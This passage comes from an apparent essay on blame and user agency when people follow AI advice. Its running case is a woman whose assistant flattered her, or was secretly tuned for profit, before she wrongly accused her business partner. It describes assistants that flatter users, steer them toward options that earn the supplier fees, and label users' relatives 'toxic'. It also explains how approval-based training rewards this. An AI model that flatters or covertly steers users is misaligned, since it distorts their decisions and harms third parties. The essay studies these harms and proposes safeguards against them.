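where X is her decision and Y is the system's output. The top line is how uncertain we remain about her decision once we know what the system recommended, and the bottom line is how uncertain we were before. The share is 1 if she decides independently of the system and 0 if its output always settles what she does.

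Suppose a bank employee and the AI system that advises her each approve half of all loan applications. If she agrees with the system 95% of the time, whether it recommends approval or rejection, her share in the decisions is 0.29. At 99% agreement, it is 0.08. In two laboratory experiments, people's actual contributions, and how much they felt they had contributed, closely matched such predictions. The exception was people who were bad at the task but relied too little on a much better system, and so contributed more than they should have.

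This is a useful measure of influence but a poor measure of blame. The employee's share might be 0.08 because her manager gives her ten seconds for each application, which puts her in a crumple zone. It could also be 0.08 because she has all afternoon but spends it on her phone, in which case she is to blame for her low share.

It also doesn't show who influenced whom. If an assistant always agrees with what Maya already thinks, her decisions will match its advice perfectly and her share will be zero, even though her views shaped the advice. Maya was not in a crumple zone when she wrote to her partner, because she had weeks to think and nothing stopped her from speaking to him.

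### Why blame is not a fixed sum

In many experiments and civil trials, people have to divide responsibility into percentages, so they can only reduce one party's share by increasing another's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a firm's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. More than a third gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

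The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without giving the AI a share. In 71 of 97 cases, at least some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, rather than all of it going to the company. Many of these jurors had scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 of 95 cases the user or victim received more than a proportional increase would have given them. One juror, who had first assigned 15% of the fault to the AI, lowered the company's share from 40% to 30% and raised the victim's from 10% to 25%.

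Courts need percentages of responsibility because damages are a fixed sum. If an injury costs $100,000, the defendants' payments should not add up to $150,000. But in some American cases, under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the defendants at fault, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves.

Moral blame has no fixed total to be divided among the people at fault. Suppose a pharmacist puts the wrong drug in a bottle and labels it correctly as that drug, and a nurse whose job is to read the label doesn't look. Either of them could have saved the patient. Learning of the pharmacist's mistake doesn't change how bad the nurse's own failure was. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged in much the same way when they rated each party on a separate scale. In all four stories, the ratings for the person and the AI added up to well over 100.

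Now suppose the pharmacist had also mislabeled the bottle. The nurse reads the label carefully and gives the drug. She is not to blame, because she had good reason to believe the label, and this excuse would be just as good if a printing fault had caused the error. This fits the philosophical theories on which a person's responsibility depends on her own knowledge and control, not on whether somebody else is guilty.

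One of Carro and Lagnado's later experiments may be evidence against this. It added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants then blamed the user less, especially if she had only asked the AI to make money, while their view of the AI hardly changed. They may have been treating blame as a fixed amount to be divided among the humans. But they may also have reasonably excused the user because she couldn't be expected to foresee a danger that the developer never tested for.

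So even if we blame the supplier for tuning Maya's assistant for profit, we still have to ask what the tuning gave her reason to believe and what she could have done to find out the truth.

### What a user owes in checking advice

How carefully a user should check AI advice depends on what could go wrong. A common test of negligence in American law compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose Maya was 90% sure that her partner was stealing, and suppose a false accusation would cost him £40,000. The 10% chance that she was wrong made the expected harm £4,000, and she could have avoided most of it by spending an afternoon going through the books with him. She owed him that check whether or not he was stealing.

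Under the same test, someone who wants a recipe needs to take very little care, but people need to take more when the harm is hard to undo. Maya could return the shop's money in a minute but could not take back the letter. She also owed more care because the harm would fall on someone else, who had no say in it. If she had risked only her own savings, rashness would have been mainly her own business.

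A check has to be independent of the advice. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure adds little if it is still relying on the same one-sided account. Penn State reports an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. He made the same mistake in both versions of the case, but nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand. Participants may have valued the independent first reading, or just that he looked twice.

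A person's ability to check the advice matters, as well as the stakes. Leib and colleagues mention that judges fined American lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and clients pay him to do it. A tenant who asks an assistant about an eviction notice can't be expected to research housing law, though she could call a free advice line before she stops paying rent. A man who asks how to help his choking father has no time to check the answer.

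We also can't fairly blame people for missing an influence that almost nobody notices. Warnings did not protect people who wrote with biased autocomplete, and someone in acute distress may be unable to step back from a conversation that is making things worse. The duty to check advice is easier to meet when it calls for a specific act, such as opening the accounts or phoning the person concerned, than when it calls for constant suspicion. In the British trial of personal advice, people followed the advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low, so there was no sign that they take this duty more seriously when more is at stake.

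Maya is most to blame in the version where the assistant offered both sides, because it told her which check to make and she ignored it. The flattery partly excuses her for feeling so certain. The secret tuning is a better excuse for moving the money, since she had no way of knowing that the supplier would profit from it. But neither excuses her for failing to ask her partner about the receipts, because in every version she knew that the assistant had only her side of the story.

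## Which safeguards would protect users' agency and keep responsibility clear?

Maya might not have accused her business partner if she had first heard his explanations for the odd receipts. The most useful safeguards would prompt users to make this kind of check while it could still change their decision. Some precautions used by clinics that offer deep brain stimulation (DBS) could be adapted for AI assistants, but others would not work. Experiments suggest that people rely less on wrong advice if they think before they see it, but they don't enjoy being made to. The evidence for most other measures is thin. The law protects children from manipulative chatbots far more than it protects adults like Maya.

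### Precautions before surgery

People can't guard against an influence they don't know about. Lucas, the hypothetical patient who gambled away his savings, had no reason to hand over his bank card because his doctors never mentioned gambling. Real patients may be similarly unprepared. The review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes Australian interviews with patients and caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. The interviewees seemed to know little about the risk of personality change, although some of the patients did change.

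Informing patients does not always give them realistic expectations. *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes patients with Parkinson's disease who had discussed their expectations with several members of the clinical team. The symptoms they most often hoped to relieve still included ones unrelated to movement, which typically respond poorly to DBS.

A patient may also stop judging herself by her old standards, as when an apathetic patient no longer minds being apathetic. A record made before surgery would give her something to compare herself with. In *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, Hurley (2024) proposes worksheets on which a patient and her caregiver write down the values, goals and traits they hope the treatment will not change. Hurley calls the worksheets very preliminary and reports no test of them.

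Patients can at least name the traits they care about. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease and their care partners, who rated the characteristics each patient most feared losing. On average, they rated these traits as stronger after surgery than before. Some patients may still have gotten worse, and the study does not show that keeping a record improved anyone's decisions.

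Maya would have needed a record of what she believed and how sure she was. If she had written in the first week that there was a 10% chance her partner was stealing, she could have asked in the sixth week what she had learned since then, apart from the assistant's opinion. A record of her values would not have helped much, because they did not change.

Other people may notice changes that a patient misses. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* recommends personality tests before and during treatment, and reports that people who know the patient add useful information. De Haan and colleagues also think that the patient's view of a change should not be the only consideration. But an exhausted caregiver might push for surgery to make her own life easier. Hurley would therefore involve caregivers without requiring their consent.

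An AI supplier cannot ask a user's family or friends whether he has changed, so the user has to involve other people himself, although an assistant could suggest it.

Gilbert and colleagues went further after interviewing patients with the epilepsy implant that gave warnings. They suggested measuring patients' self-image before surgery and possibly excluding those who already struggled with how their illness affected it. They argued that an experimental trial is not treatment, so the people it excludes lose no treatment. This argument doesn't apply to AI assistants. A lonely or anxious tenant may be more vulnerable to flattery than other people, but excluding her could deprive her of help she needs to understand her eviction notice.

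### Precautions while the implant is working

Pugh and colleagues encourage patients to reflect on changes in their moods and behaviour with the stimulation on and off, and to see whether they accept the changes over time. Closing a chatbot is a poor substitute for switching off the stimulation, because users keep the beliefs they formed during the conversation. Maya could instead open a new conversation and describe the dispute as her partner would. If the assistant sided with him, she would know that it tends to agree with whoever is telling the story, so its agreement with her was not evidence that he was stealing.

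Patients can also give instructions in advance. Karl, the hypothetical gambler whose doctors did warn him, could have agreed before surgery that his wife would take his bank card if he started to bet. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. A user might tell an assistant not to help her write to her former husband after midnight. This is weaker protection than Karl's because she can cancel the instruction or open another chatbot.

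Adaptive deep brain stimulation raises a different problem, since the patient agrees once but the device keeps changing what it does. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*. One suggested that the device could alert the patient before adjusting the current, so that she could override the change. An AI assistant's supplier could likewise tell users when it changes how the assistant gives advice. Another researcher was wary of giving patients too much control, because someone whose implant stimulates the brain's reward system might misuse it.

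Doctors can usually reduce stimulation that causes trouble, though the symptoms may return. Users can't reverse every act, so an assistant should suggest reversible ones first. Maya could have asked the bank to require both owners' signatures for large payments, which would have protected the shop's money without accusing anyone.

Patients may need support when a trial ends. Nine of the 23 researchers were concerned about continued care or device maintenance. One team thought it best to give participants rechargeable implants that would provide ordinary stimulation for about nine years but could not sense brain activity. When suppliers withdraw or alter an AI assistant, they could at least give users notice and let them keep their records.

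| Clinical precaution | Version for AI assistants | Who would act | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about personality change | Warning that the assistant has heard only one side | Supplier | Well, if the user can act on it |
| Record of values | Record of values, beliefs and how sure the user is | User | Well, once it includes beliefs |
| Reports from relatives | Showing the advice to someone who knows the situation | User | Partly |
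| Excluding vulnerable patients | Refusing vulnerable adults | Supplier | Badly |
| Reflection with stimulation on and off | Retelling the dispute from the other side | User | Only in this changed form |
| Advance instructions | Standing instructions to delay or refuse help | User and supplier | Partly, because users can cancel them |
| Reducing the stimulation | Taking reversible steps first | User and supplier | For acts but not beliefs |
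| Care after a trial | Notice of changes and access to records | Supplier | Well |

### Thinking before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's answer first may never form their own view. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 people, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

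Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more from the designs than people who don't, so the users who most need them may benefit least.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They took no longer than the others, so asking for a first opinion may not slow people down the way making them wait does.

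Thinking first can also make people less accurate, because they may reject good advice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and thinking first reduces how often people follow correct advice from 90% to 80% and wrong advice from 60% to 40%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy falls from 85% to 78%, but if it is right half the time, their accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. With these invented figures, thinking first raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time.

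Making people think first about everything would therefore be a mistake. A user who wants to know a tax deadline would lose time and perhaps accuracy. The case for making users think first is stronger when the assistant has poor information, for example about the motives of someone it knows only from a description.

Questions about values give an assistant another reason to ask first. *Who's in Charge?* treats values as something each person must discover for herself, and warns that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement may disempower her, even with good intentions. In some of the conversations in that study, the assistant firmly called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" without trying to help the user clarify what mattered to her. An assistant could first ask a user what she wants from the relationship and what she would regret. The two experiments do not show whether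 this works, because their questions had better and worse answers.

### Changing what the assistant does

Maya's evidence was one-sided, so the obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask what her partner said about the receipts. That would help more than a standard paragraph of arguments for the other side, because his answers might change what the receipts show. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery can't tell us how much hearing the other person's side helps, because the AI models they compared differed in several ways.

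Presenting the other side can also do harm. A woman who describes bruises and threats does not need innocent explanations for her husband's behaviour, and asking him for them may put her in danger. The assistant should help her reach safety and find someone who can assess the risk. Developers therefore can't simply require balance in every conversation.

A pause makes most sense just before a step that is hard to undo. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked an assistant for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The assistant supplied the emojis and told users to wait three or four hours before sending, but the wait was meant to impress the recipient rather than give the user time to think. An assistant could instead leave a serious letter unfinished until the user had written its main point in her own words, or suggest that she reread it the next morning.

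Reminders to take regular breaks are a cruder measure. A reminder after three hours might help someone who has been talking to a chatbot all night, but Maya could have used the assistant for 20 minutes a day for six weeks without triggering one.

Records would help most when people later disagree about responsibility. They should show who first suggested moving the shop's money, what the assistant knew at the time and which warnings it gave. The assistant's supplier would have to keep the records Maya could not see, such as instructions to favour accounts that earned the supplier a fee. Even a complete record would show only the order of events. If the assistant suggested the move first, Maya may still have been about to suggest it herself.

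Such records also put people's privacy at risk. Nearly all the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed worried about the privacy or security of brain data, and one wondered whether the data could be used as evidence in lawsuits. Chat records are easier to read than brain recordings, and prosecutors already use them. Users should be able to keep their own copies, and suppliers should delete intimate conversations once they no longer need them.

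### Why approval can be a poor teacher

Developers are unlikely to reduce flattery by rewarding whatever users like. They often train a preference model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. In a common version, if one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it with probability

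1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose 60% of users would rather be told that a partner they suspect is a thief than be asked about his side of the story. The flattering answer then scores about 0.4 points higher, and training makes such answers more common. Three months later, when some accusations have turned out to be false, 60% of the same users might prefer the question. It would then score about 0.4 points higher, but the developer would no longer be collecting their preferences.

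*Who's in Charge?* found that users tended to approve of potentially disempowering conversations, and it notes that most preference data measures this kind of short-term approval. Developers could ask for some ratings weeks later, but many users would not reply, and those who still believed something false would have no reason to change their rating.

Developers also use written rules in training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. It also treats influence the model would not want to disclose as a sign of manipulation. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, tell a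 model not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of its own agenda.

These rules fit the analysis of Maya's case well, but they are not evidence of how a model behaves. Outside researchers would need to test whether assistants follow them in long conversations with upset users, where flattery is most likely. The rules also do little to stop a supplier from secretly tuning its own product, though publishing them makes it easier to show that the supplier misled its customers.

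### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only when the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

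In the version of Maya's case where the supplier secretly tuned the assistant, the supplier might have broken this law, since she made a decision she would otherwise have avoided and her partner suffered for it. Unintended flattery is harder to bring under the ban because, unless a technique is subliminal, it must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, even though the supplier need not intend the harm.

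Elizalde Carranza argues in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the Act also covers AI systems that assist brain devices, such as software that decides when to stimulate the brain. The same ban could then apply to an adaptive implant and to a chatbot. Elizalde Carranza concludes that people may not need new "neurorights" to protect their minds from such devices.

The Act's human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those banks use to assess people's creditworthiness. The people who oversee these systems must be able to override them and be aware of the risk of relying on them too much. An amending regulation postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates this regulation to 8 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit, and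 from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary personal advice is generally not high-risk, so these duties would not have helped Maya.

Even where the duties apply, a company could give its staff a meaningless choice. Faas and colleagues, who ran the drone experiment, warn designers against "pseudo-choices", such as letting someone reject the only action that might prevent a crash. They argue such choices should not count as oversight under the Act. They also want companies to tell overseers clearly what they are responsible for, so that nobody ends up in a moral crumple zone.

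### What American states require

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. Twelve had passed laws on them by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the others take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and suppliers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

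These laws can apply to more than apps sold as artificial friends. California's law covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

Newer laws regulate how chatbots influence people as well as what they disclose. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) describes Oregon's and Washington's laws as expanding regulation to chatbot design and the pursuit of engagement. Washington's law restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the example of a chatbot asking a child to buy something to keep the relationship going.

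New York went further in October 2026. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that from 1 January 2027 companion chatbots may not flatter users under 18, claim to have emotions or encourage secrecy. The state's attorney general can sue developers who break the law. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the prohibited categories were broad or undefined, which makes it hard to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behavior. For example, a court may have to decide whether a chatbot flatters a child when it tells her she has solved an equation well.

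The text of *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* in AGORA requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours for users known to be minors. A law signed in September 2026 replaces this rule with broader duties, most of which start on 1 July 2027. Suppliers that let children use their chatbots will have to assess risks before release, undergo independent audits and turn off long-term memory by default. New York and Washington require reminders every three hours in long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

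Turning off memory makes it harder for a chatbot to build a relationship with a child, but it would also erase any record of her values or of instructions she gave in advance. That may be a sensible trade for a 12-year-old. It would be better to let adults see, correct and delete what an assistant remembers.

Maya would gain little from these state laws. She knew she was talking to an AI system, and the bans on flattery and manipulation mostly protect minors. Adults may need narrower rules, such as a duty to disclose any payment the supplier receives when a user follows its assistant's advice.

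### Would these safeguards treat adults like children?

Adults can reasonably object if software delays their letters for their own good. They are entitled to make rash decisions about their own savings, and a tenant facing a deadline may not have time for a pause. Users should therefore be able to switch off most of these measures. The objection is weaker when the harm would fall on somebody else, such as Maya's partner, and asking her to wait until the morning would have inconvenienced her very little.

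A safeguard can also impose the designer's values. If an assistant questions one woman's decision to leave her church but not another woman's decision to join one, it is steering them both. Developers could reduce this risk by basing pauses on facts, such as whether a step is reversible or whether the assistant has heard from everyone involved, rather than on whether the choice seems wise.

Some users prefer to defer. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deference is not harmful in itself, and that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower anyone, as when people who use satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. It also accepts that users' approval of disempowering conversations may reflect a lasting wish to defer. A man who has thought about it and wants an assistant to choose his pension fund should be free to let it. His choice is informed only if he knows whether the assistant's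 supplier profits from the recommendation, and he should be able to take the decision back.

Warnings may protect suppliers more than users. A company that prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer can later say that it warned Maya, although she can't tell from the notice which answer to doubt. Warning the people who wrote with biased autocomplete didn't protect them either.

Karl's doctors gave him a better warning, because they named the danger and told him how to guard against it. A warning should shift blame to a user only if she can understand it, still has time to act on it and knows what to do. If the assistant had told Maya to ask her partner about the three largest receipts before sending the letter, it would have been fair to blame her more for ignoring that advice.
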